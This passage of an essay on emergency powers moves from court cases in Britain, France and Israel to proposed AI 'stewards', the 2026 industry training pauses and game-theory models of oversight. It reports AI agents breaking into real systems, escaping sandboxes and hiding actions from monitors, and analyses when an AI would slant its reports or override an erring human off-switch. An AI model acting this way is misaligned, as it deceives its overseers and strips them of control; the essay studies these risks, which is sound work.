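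This approach let the court help people in detention without deciding whether the danger was over. The judges needed no secret intelligence to see that the scheme was inconsistent. But the ruling did not free anyone by itself, because British courts can't strike down a statute, only declare it incompatible with the convention. Parliament let the detention power lapse three months later, in March 2005, and Britain withdrew its derogation.

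Eleven former detainees then took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the Court agreed with the House of Lords on both questions. The applicants had argued that an emergency must be temporary, and the United Nations Human Rights Committee takes the same view of emergency measures. The Court replied that its case law had never explicitly required this, although an emergency's length might affect whether a measure was proportionate. It added that the conflict in Northern Ireland showed that an emergency could last for many years.

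Declining to set a time limit is realistic, since some dangers do last for decades and a court could only guess at the right limit. But it also means setting aside the most obvious sign that an emergency is no longer exceptional, which is how long it has lasted. A government in its fifteenth year of derogation has to defend each measure, but it doesn't have to explain why its people still live in exceptional conditions.

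### Endings that kept the powers

In the same month of 2005 that Parliament gave up the detention power, it created "control orders", which let the home secretary impose long curfews, electronic tags and limits on visitors. The orders were milder than prison, but they could be used against more people because they applied to British citizens as well as foreigners. The government said they were compatible with the convention, so it no longer needed to claim an emergency.

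After gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015, the French government declared a state of emergency under a law of 1955. Prefects, who represent the state in each region, could order house arrests and police searches without a judge's approval. Parliament extended the emergency six times.

In January 2016 the French human rights league asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to suspend the emergency or order the president to reconsider it. The judge accepted that he could review the matter but refused the request because he found that the danger had not disappeared. The recent attacks were evidence for that finding, but he also applied a test under which it is very hard to show that a president was clearly wrong.

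President Hollande announced on 14 July 2016 that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and within days Parliament voted for another six months. After this, a president would have needed courage to announce an end to the emergency without something to replace it.

France's emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after President Macron signed a new counter-terrorism law. Under this law, prefects could still confine a suspect to his home municipality, close places of worship and set up security zones, and the police could still search homes. Parliament set the main provisions to expire at the end of 2020, later extended them, and made them permanent in 2021.

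The new French law narrows the emergency powers. It requires a judge's permission for a search, and a suspect must be free to lead a normal family and working life. Prefects can use the powers only against terrorism, whereas under the emergency they had also confined environmental activists to their homes during the 2015 climate conference. But by moving these powers into ordinary law, legislators ended the regular debate about whether the powers were still necessary.

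Israel has been under a state of emergency since 19 May 1948, when its provisional legislature declared one five days after independence, during a war with neighbouring Arab states. The declaration had no expiry date until a constitutional law that took effect in 1996 limited any declaration to one year. The parliament, the Knesset, has renewed it ever since, partly because many unrelated statutes depend on it. If the Knesset let it lapse, the government would lose detention powers and the legal basis for some routine economic controls.

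The Association for Civil Rights in Israel asked the High Court in 1999 to declare the emergency over. The judges kept the case open for thirteen years while pressing the government to end ordinary statutes' dependence on the emergency. They dismissed it in 2012, noting some progress and Israel's continuing security dangers. In 2016 the Knesset wrote a number of the older emergency powers against terrorism into a permanent statute. In Israel, as in France, the practical way out of an emergency was to make some of its powers part of ordinary law.

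These cases support part of Agamben's diagnosis, since the techniques outlasted the emergency or spread beyond it. They also show that anyone asking whether an emergency has ended should check the statute book as well as the official declaration. Rossiter's demand that no emergency measure become permanent is the relevant standard, and neither France nor Israel met it.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

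Court cases are a biased sample, because people sue mostly where a lawsuit might achieve something. Political scientists have tried to avoid this bias by comparing many countries. *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. It found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to lose some of its democratic qualities, such as fair elections and a free press, in years when it was under a state of emergency.

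The figure compares two risks, so its importance depends on how large the ordinary risk is. If 4 in 100 democracies declined in a normal year, 7 in 100 would decline under an emergency, and a country that declared one would still be much more likely to keep its democracy than to damage it.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A war or an economic collapse may lead a government to declare an emergency and also damage democracy in other ways. Or a leader who already intends to weaken the courts may declare an emergency because it is convenient. Lührmann and Rooney describe emergencies as an ideal tool for such leaders. In that case the emergency does help the leader weaken the courts, but forbidding it might only lead them to look for another means.

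Measurement is also a problem. Studies of this kind rely on ratings by country experts, and an emergency that restricts assembly and the press may lower a country's rating almost by definition. Some of the apparent decline may therefore be the emergency itself, and would disappear when it ended. In a data set of declared emergencies, France would appear to be back to normal from November 2017.

In *Emergencies* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt report that nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and they compare how much each favours the executive. They found that the more advantages a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die in a natural disaster of a given severity. They had expected generous powers to help governments save lives. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for increasing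 their power. They also found that basic rights suffer more where it is easier to declare an emergency.

If constitutional limits mattered as little as Schmitt thought, stricter limits would not change what governments do. The finding on rights suggests that they do. But countries with honest officials and a strong opposition may be more likely to adopt strict rules, and would probably treat people better in a crisis under any rules. Bjørnskov and Voigt can adjust for wealth or type of government, but hardly for everything that makes officials obey a constitution.

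Neither study settles whether it matters who ends an emergency. To find out, researchers would need to record, for each emergency, who had the legal power to end it, who actually ended it, how long it lasted after the danger had faded, and which of its powers survived in other laws. The third is the hardest to measure, because someone would first have to decide when the danger had faded.

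## Proposals for an AI steward and the training pauses of 2026

Constitutions give emergency powers to a person or an assembly. Some writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether a machine should hold them instead, because they expect new technology to let small groups cause mass destruction. This AI steward would watch for such dangers and stop them, by force if necessary. Nobody has built one, so we have only its proponents' accounts of how its rule would end. In 2026, though, AI companies repeatedly had to decide whether a danger from their own systems had passed, which is a small real example of self-certification.

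### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, imagined an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to surveillance systems worldwide and controlling a large force of robots. He argued that nobody could halt technological progress, that individuals would be able to do increasing damage with fewer resources, and that humans would fail to keep watch. The nanny would suppress dangerous inventions while people worked out how to reach a good "Singularity", his term for a future transformed by machines far more intelligent than humans. He called the idea odious, but thought government was odious too and still necessary.

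One of the programmed goals of Goertzel's AI nanny is to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a limit he called "somewhat arbitrary". The nanny itself, rather than a parliament or voters, would trigger the handover, because its builders had given it that goal and a strong inhibition against changing its goals. The abstract of his 2012 article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also mentions a nanny with no end date, which would prevent the Singularity forever.

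The 200-year term is a sunset clause, like the Roman dictator's six months. But a Roman dictator gave his power back to the consuls, whereas the nanny would pass it to another machine. Goertzel's mandate requires only that this successor be more intelligent. By Hobbes's test for dictators, the nanny would be a temporary monarch, since the people could not dismiss it before its term ended.

Goertzel considered that the 200-year limit might turn out to be too long or too short. If people learned after 20 years how to build a safe successor, he recommended patiently waiting the other 180. His wording, "within 200 years", seems to allow an earlier handover, but then the nanny would have to judge when the time had come. If people had still not solved the problem after 200 years, he suggested launching the nanny again, perhaps with a better condition for giving up control, but he didn't say who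 would decide this.

The nanny would also influence how soon it could be replaced. One of its goals is to prevent technologies that threaten its ability to pursue its other goals. Until the handover, a more intelligent AI would be such a technology, so the nanny would have to decide how far researchers could go in building one.

Goertzel included two safeguards. The nanny would be strongly inhibited from doing things that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and it would listen to thoughtful people who said it had misunderstood its goals. Both safeguards depend on the nanny's own judgement. It would estimate what the majority wanted without holding a vote, much as the French Convention of 1793 spoke for a people who had no other way to speak. Goertzel admitted that the nanny might also misinterpret the instruction to be open-minded. He answered only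 "Oops" to the possibility that somebody might discover a fatal flaw after the launch, with no way to undo it.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe AI nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of "Friendly AI", according to *Nanny AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the GreaterWrong site. Friendly AI means a system that stays good for humans even as it makes itself far more intelligent. Goertzel thought the nanny would be much easier to build because it would not improve itself rapidly. He may be right about self-improvement, but the nanny would still need the right goals from the start, and its power over the world would make any mistake in them hard to correct.

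### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

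Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent serious crimes by individuals or solve problems that require them to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

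Bostrom thinks that if a technology like the easy bomb appeared, states would need to intercept anyone who started preparing to use it. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI programs would flag suspicious behaviour, and human officers would decide how to respond. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. If the danger came from states, the world would need a global authority able to make them comply.

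Bostrom presents the hypothesis as one reason to build an AI steward, but he does not propose one or judge overall whether the world should build it. He also lists serious dangers, including a world government that adopts a bad ideology and never allows alternatives.

Bostrom says the easy bomb vulnerability closes when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage, or when people lose the ability to make the bomb. If neither happens, the world is permanently vulnerable. This is a better test than "public safety and order", but somebody must still decide what is affordable and what damage is acceptable. In his discussion of policing and global governance, he sets out no procedure for making that decision or for dismantling the system afterwards.

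He thinks a danger might come with only hours or days of warning, so he considers building the surveillance system in advance and keeping it on standby. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such an architecture would be "difficult to dismantle". With a standby system, intense surveillance could stop when the danger ended, but the means to restart it would remain.

Bostrom also suggests a design in which several independent parties must give permission before the system can operate. He offers this as protection against abuse, but it would also let any one party end the surveillance by withholding permission. The drawback, which Cole also found in Ackerman's escalator, is that if the danger were real, one mistaken refusal could lead to a catastrophe. Bostrom does not insist on shared control, however. He writes that, for his hypothesis, it would in theory be enough if one superpower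 could impose a solution on everyone "in a sufficiently dire emergency". That superpower would presumably judge for itself how dire the emergency was and when it had ended.

### Whether today's models may override their overseers

*AI 2027*, a more recent scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, presents an AI with such powers as a danger. In one of its two endings, the American and Chinese governments accept a single AI, designed by their own AI systems, to enforce peace between them, and that AI later kills almost everybody.

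The companies that build the most capable models currently forbid them to take control on their own judgement. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight, for example by deceiving its overseers or resisting shutdown, even when Claude is confident that it is right. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, bars its models from pursuing goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. A model that declared an emergency and seized power to deal with it would break either set of rules.

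Anthropic's rule applies to the present period of AI development, and the company expects to allow more autonomy as trust in AI systems grows. For now, it also wants to avoid giving AI systems great power that nobody could take back, the kind Goertzel's nanny would have for 200 years. But under the constitution, Anthropic itself judges when its models have earned more trust.

Written rules also do not guarantee how an AI will behave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The testers had incorrectly told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic's preliminary finding was that the models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

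### Who ended the training pauses

Anthropic had looked for such incidents because, during a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI then stopped part of their work, mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

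| Company | What stopped | When it restarted | When the company said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After two weeks | 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August | 1 September |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models, and riskier reinforcement learning | Mostly by the end of August | 31 August |
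| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 1 October | 23 October |

*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that each company halted only the parts of its work that it could not trust. In every case the company itself decided when to restart, and its published account mentions no outside body that had to agree.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company was holding back its largest training run until smaller runs gave more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the run had restarted because new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI reported that in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, an older model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests,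 and its new model, Astra, never did. But it offered these results mainly as evidence that Astra was safe to release. It gave no threshold that the restarted run had to meet, so an outsider could not tell whether the evidence was good enough.

In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused again. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Because that condition depends on the company's own confidence, only OpenAI can tell when it has been met.

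OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training after 11 days. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort to exploit.

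OpenAI announced this restart three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

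Anthropic gave a more detailed account of its own mistakes. In April, months before the incidents became public, it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use too long. By the end of August it had built a new program to detect escape attempts and resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review.

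This piecemeal approach resembles what Dyzenhaus recommended for detention, where officials have to justify each measure separately. It is better than a single announcement that the danger is over, because a company can restart the safe parts without claiming that everything is safe. OpenAI also adopted a sensible default for individual warnings. Its staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious security breach within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. But the two companies' own employees carried out these reviews.

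### How a pause differs from a steward's rule

A company that pauses its training restricts itself and gains no power over anyone else. Customers who dislike the pause can use another company's models, whereas nobody could escape a steward with worldwide control. Governments and courts can still give the company orders.

A holder of emergency powers is tempted to end the emergency too late, but a company that pauses loses money and perhaps its lead over competitors, so it is likely to end the pause too early. OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. In both cases, the party with the most to gain from a particular answer decides whether the danger has passed.

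A sunset clause is useful for emergency powers but can make a training pause worse. If the pause lapsed after two weeks, training would restart whether or not anybody had fixed the problem. A pause should instead continue by default until somebody other than the company agrees that it can end.

Companies can also change their own rules about pausing. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In August, Anthropic distinguished a company's decisions to slow itself down from an industry-wide slowdown, which would need coordination with governments and outside verification. It called for a mechanism for an industry-wide slowdown as soon as possible.

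### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. The team's six members have office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish.

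OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These arrangements are temporary and narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. METR will look at OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That could give outsiders a view of the kind of training OpenAI restarted by itself in August.

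OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise. He thought it plausibly met a weaker commitment, the voluntary White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September.

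The reported terms of both programmes cover what evaluators may see, whom they may question and what they may publish, but give them no power to stop a training run or block a restart. If METR had been inside OpenAI on these terms on 28 August, it could have criticised the decision publicly, perhaps after a delay, but the run would have gone ahead.

Publication can still make a difference, because a company that wants to restart has to consider that a credible organisation may soon contradict its account. Like the opposition committees in Ackerman's scheme, the evaluators see evidence that journalists and legislators don't, but nobody votes after hearing from the evaluators. The check is also weaker because companies choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an agreement with a critical one.

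In November California sued OpenAI, bringing the matter before a court, which, unlike an evaluator, can order a company to stop. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

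## Can an AI steward certify on its own that the danger has passed?

California can sue OpenAI because the company has offices, bank accounts and directors within reach of the state's courts. But an AI steward like the one Goertzel imagined would control much of the force that courts rely on, so its builders would have to settle in advance how its rule ends. The simplest arrangement is to let the steward decide when the danger has passed.

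### Commissar or sovereign

Such a steward formally resembles Schmitt's commissar. An existing authority, such as a conference of states, would appoint it to a defined task, such as stopping anyone from releasing an engineered virus, and would give it no mandate to write a new constitution. But whoever appoints a commissar can also cancel the commission at any time. If the steward alone certifies that the danger has passed, nobody else can end its task, and by the definition in *Political Theology* it is sovereign until it issues the certificate. The wording of the mandate doesn't change this, just as Cromwell's commission didn't prevent him from becoming sovereign.

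A steward might also become sovereign in effect while an assembly kept the right to dismiss it. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) applies Schmitt's definition of sovereignty to governments that rely on algorithms, and argues that the human ruler becomes the "passive consumer of a pre-processed reality". He still signs the decisions, but the software selects what he sees. Unlike past rulers, whose ministers took power by intrigue, he hands it over voluntarily because he cannot absorb all the information, and he feels helped rather than coerced.

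Informing the person who decides can't be enough to make an AI steward sovereign, since generals who briefed kings were not sovereign. A king who doubts his general can send someone else to look, and can dismiss the general. An assembly with a right of recall is in the same position only if it can find out that the danger has passed, it can learn something from the steward's reports, and the steward would stop when asked or someone could make it stop.

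### What ten quiet years prove

Suppose a treaty organisation sets up a steward because it fears that small groups can now build a devastating weapon. The numbers here are invented for illustration. People start out 50 per cent confident that the danger is real. If it is, there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe each year without the steward, and the steward cuts this to 0.1 per cent. If it isn't, no catastrophe happens with or without the steward.

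With the steward in charge, a decade without a catastrophe is 99 per cent likely even if the danger is real, and certain if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, such a decade lowers the probability that the danger is real only from 50 to 49.75 per cent. Even 200 years without a catastrophe, the full term of Goertzel's nanny, would lower it only to 45 per cent.

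Without the steward, a quiet decade would have been only 35 per cent likely if the danger was real, so ten quiet years would lower the probability that it was real from 50 to 26 per cent. But if the danger was real, people would have run a 65 per cent risk of catastrophe to learn this.

The steward's motives make no difference here, because even an honest steward with only the calendar to go by would be stuck at 49.75 per cent. It would be guessing if it certified that the danger had passed or that it had not.

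One remedy is trial relaxation, which means lifting the controls for a while to see what happens. If the organisation lifted them all for a year and nothing happened, the probability that the danger was real would fall from 50 to 47 per cent. The trial would carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if the danger was real. Quiet alone cannot lower the probability further without more risk, because a quiet period is evidence only to the extent that it might have turned out otherwise. Getting from 50 to 10 per cent would require running an 89 per cent risk of catastrophe if the danger was real.

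A trial is more informative if it can fail on a small scale. Most people who try to build a new weapon will probably fail at first and leave traces, such as a burnt-out workshop or a strange order for chemicals. If a real danger had a 50 per cent chance of leaving a trace each year, a year's trial without one would lower the probability that the danger is real from 50 to 33 per cent, for the same 10 per cent risk. The organisation could also give up one power at a time, starting with the one that intrudes most on ordinary life.

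Trials have a weakness that better planning won't remove. If the organisers announce the trial, a patient attacker will wait until the controls end for good. If they keep it secret, people who think the cameras are still on will behave accordingly, so the organisers won't learn what those people would do otherwise.

The steward has better evidence than the calendar, because it knows how many attempts it has stopped. If outsiders can read its log of blocked attempts, they can learn from an empty log without taking any extra risk. How much they learn depends on how the steward works:

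| Situation over ten years | Yearly chance of a visible event, if the danger is real | Belief in the danger if none occurs | Risk of catastrophe, if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steward | 10% (a catastrophe) | 26% | 65% |
| Steward, secret log | 0.1% (a catastrophe) | 49.75% | 1% |
| Steward that intercepts 99% of attempts, open log | 10% (an attempt) | 26% | 1% |
| Steward that deters 90% and intercepts 90% of the rest, open log | 1% (an attempt) | 47.5% | 1% |

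When the steward works by intercepting attacks, a public log of interceptions gives people the same evidence as ten years without a steward, at a small fraction of the risk. But people who expect an attack to fail will mostly not try, and a steward with cameras everywhere would probably deter many attacks. If the log were empty, people couldn't tell whether attackers had been deterred or nobody wanted to attack.

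Deterrence can prevent attacks while the danger remains, so inspectors can examine the means of attack instead of counting attempts. For example, a laboratory can test whether a vaccine works against an engineered virus without waiting for somebody to release it. This is close to Bostrom's test for when a vulnerability has closed. It won't work for every danger, since some may have no known defence, but where it works, the result doesn't depend on anybody's restraint.

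### What a biased steward would report

The steward writes the log and may have reasons to slant it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced a standard economic model of this problem, in which a better-informed sender reports to a receiver, who then acts in a way that affects them both. In the simplest version, the danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The steward observes it and sends a message to an assembly, which decides how much power the steward keeps, also between 0 and 1. The assembly wants the power to equal the danger, while the steward wants it to equal the danger plus 0.1. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual power and its ideal. Both sides know about the steward's bias.

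If the assembly took reports at face value, a steward that saw a danger of 0.4 would report 0.5. The assembly, expecting this, would subtract 0.1, so the steward would report 0.6, and so on. No exact report is therefore credible, but Crawford and Sobel showed that the steward can still credibly report an interval that contains the true value.

In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) calculate that with a bias of 0.1 the most informative outcome has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The assembly responds by granting power equal to the midpoint of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65. The cut falls at 0.3 because a steward that sees a danger of exactly 0.3 would ideally have power of 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it is indifferent between the messages. In general, the cut is at 0.5 minus twice the bias. At a bias of 0.25 the cut reaches zero, so every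 steward would send the high message and the assembly would learn nothing.

With a bias of 0.1, a steward that sees a danger of 0.35 reports "high" and keeps power of 0.65, almost twice what the situation calls for. A steward that sees no danger can convince the assembly only that the danger is below 0.3, so it keeps power of 0.15 and the emergency never fully ends. The messages still cut the assembly's expected loss from 0.083 to 0.031.

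Over-caution can give a steward this bias even if it does not crave power. Suppose its designers fear a catastrophe and train it to weigh a missed attack more heavily, relative to an unnecessary restriction, than the assembly does. It will then favour somewhat more power than the assembly would at every level of danger.

The model leaves out some things that might help, such as noise. Surprisingly, Blume and colleagues found that a slightly unreliable channel can carry more information than a reliable one. If 1 message in 126 arrives as random noise, a steward with a bias of 0.1 can use three messages instead of two, and the assembly's loss falls slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

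Honesty may matter more, because the sender in the theoretical model lies whenever lying benefits it, and an AI system might not. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) describes a benchmark that puts language models in the sender's position and checks whether they reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows. A steward that did so would be better than the theory predicts. But a language model's honesty in a laboratory game is weak evidence about a system that holds real power, especially if the system can tell the game from the real situation.

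### A second informant

An assembly could also consult a second informant. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, added one to the 1982 model and found that its value depends on the direction of its bias. If both informants want more power for the steward, the more biased one adds nothing. In one of their examples, the informants have biases of 1/40 and 1/9. The expected loss is 0.0083 if the assembly consults only the less biased one, and 0.0247 in the best equilibrium in which both reports matter. A second copy of the steward, with the same training, would therefore be useless as a check.

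An informant with the opposite bias always helps, unless both are extremists. Suppose the steward has a bias of 0.25, so that it would convey nothing on its own. The other informant, which wants the steward to have less power, first names a level of danger. The steward may object, but the assembly will follow the objection only if the steward names a level at least 0.5 higher. If the first informant tells the truth, the steward gains nothing by objecting, because a level 0.5 higher exceeds its ideal by as much as the truth falls short of it. If the first informant understates the danger, the steward objects and ends up with more power than if the first informant had been honest. So the first informant tells the truth. In this equilibrium the assembly learns the exact danger whenever it is below 0.5, which includes every case in which it might want to end the emergency. The published version,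 *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that the assembly can learn the whole truth if the rules let the two informants rebut each other in an extended debate.

Friedrich and Hayek wanted a body that gains power when the emergency ends, and this gives a precise reason for one. Such a body is biased toward ending the emergency, and that opposing bias makes the steward's reports useful.

However, the result assumes that both informants observe the danger perfectly. An assembly that gets all its data from the steward's cameras has no second informant. It needs its own instruments, such as inspectors who can visit laboratories and satellites that the steward doesn't control. These may make the steward's reports less informative, since Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, found that this can happen to an expert's report when the decision maker has an independent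 signal. Deciding whom to consult gets harder if the second informant knows much less than the steward. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first drop the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful, but beyond some point the leader drops the informed one. A steward could be so biased that people would do better to rely on their own poorer information.

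### Whether the steward would let people stop it

Suppose the assembly decides, on good evidence, that the emergency is over and tells the steward to shut down. The steward can't pursue any goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, examines when a machine would leave its off switch alone despite this.

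In their game, the machine can carry out a plan without asking, which includes disabling the switch, or it can switch itself off, or it can propose the plan and let a human decide. Its objective is the human's good, but it is unsure whether the plan would achieve that. Suppose the plan is to govern for another year. With invented payoffs, continuing is worth +10 to people with probability 0.9, because the danger persists, and −20 with probability 0.1, because the danger has passed and the controls only do harm. Switching off is worth 0.

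Suppose a steward thinks its plan has a 0.9 chance of being good, with a value of 10, and a 0.1 chance of being bad, with a value of −20, while stopping has a value of 0. If it continues without asking, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If it asks a human who never makes mistakes, she stops it only when the plan is bad, so the expected value rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for the machine, and is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

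Real judges make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e* in either case, deferring is worth 9 − 11*e*, which drops below 7 once she errs more than 18 per cent of the time. Above that error rate, a steward that cares only about people's good does better by ignoring her. The paper's example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

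The threshold also falls as the steward becomes surer of itself. If it is 99 per cent confident that the danger persists, it will override a judge who errs more than 2 per cent of the time. If it is certain, any chance of error is enough. The paper gives a formula for a human who errs mostly when little is at stake and a machine whose belief about the plan's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to defer is

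σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where E[π′] measures how closely the human's choices follow the plan's real value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. Uncertainty works in favour of deferring, and a strong opinion works against it.

So the remedy is to build a steward that stays unsure what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that uncertainty is necessary for a machine to leave its off switch alone when the human's rationality is limited. But designers can't just make the machine more uncertain, because an under-confident machine is ineffective. A steward that asked permission before every raid, for example, would be too slow to stop a fast attack.

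The remedy has other limits. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result applies only to a machine that already pursues the human's interests, which nobody knows how to ensure. The 2016 paper notes that in its game the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about the objective. A machine with other sources may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls deference "hostage to the information architecture" for this reason. A steward that hears everyone's conversations would have more sources of information about what people want than any government has had.

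The game also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a woman asks an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two the deletion code fits. The four combinations are equally likely:

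| Her system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human's best rule is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. They average 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. She is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her interests exactly, yet under their best joint plan it acts without her approval half the time.

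Garber and colleagues prove that a machine never needs to defer to a human if it knows everything she knows, and that it can always defer to her if she knows everything it knows. Between these extremes, the machine sometimes defers less when the human learns more, or when it gains a limited ability to send her messages. If it can tell her everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to her. For a steward, this would mean disclosing everything it has observed to the people who decide, which is much more than a summary every six months.

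A steward with sensors everywhere would know nearly everything the assembly knew about the facts of the danger, so it would have little reason to defer on them. But sensors don't show how much danger people are willing to live with, which is a large part of deciding that conditions are normal again. As long as the steward is unsure about that, it has a reason to ask. Goertzel's nanny estimates for itself what the majority wants, so it could conclude that it doesn't need to ask.

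### Who could compel it to stop

Emergency rulers have always needed other people to enforce their orders. Papen needed policemen in Prussia, and the Roman dictator needed soldiers. When a term ran out or a court ruled, those policemen and soldiers could ask whether they still had to obey. An AI steward that controlled both the sensors and the force would not need them, so there would no longer be people to carry out the term limits and court rulings meant to end an emergency.

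A term limit is the easiest of these devices to check, because anyone can see when the date has passed. But the steward's cameras and robots would still work on that date, so its builders would have to build in a way to enforce the limit, such as robot operating licences that expire unless humans renew them, or human control of the power stations. Engineers would have to make sure that the steward couldn't get round these controls at any point in its term. OpenAI's 2026 tests of its own defences, in which some agents escaped from environments built to hold them, suggest how hard that would be.

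Renewing the same licences could require Ackerman's rising majorities. Ten states might each hold a key, with six keys needed in the first year, seven in the second and eight after that. From the third year, three states could end the steward's rule by withholding their keys. Nobody would have to fight the steward, which is a great advantage. But a system that reads ministers' messages would be able to identify which of them were wavering and what might persuade them, and it would supply much of the information on which they voted. An attacker could also switch off the world's defences by bribing or frightening only three governments.

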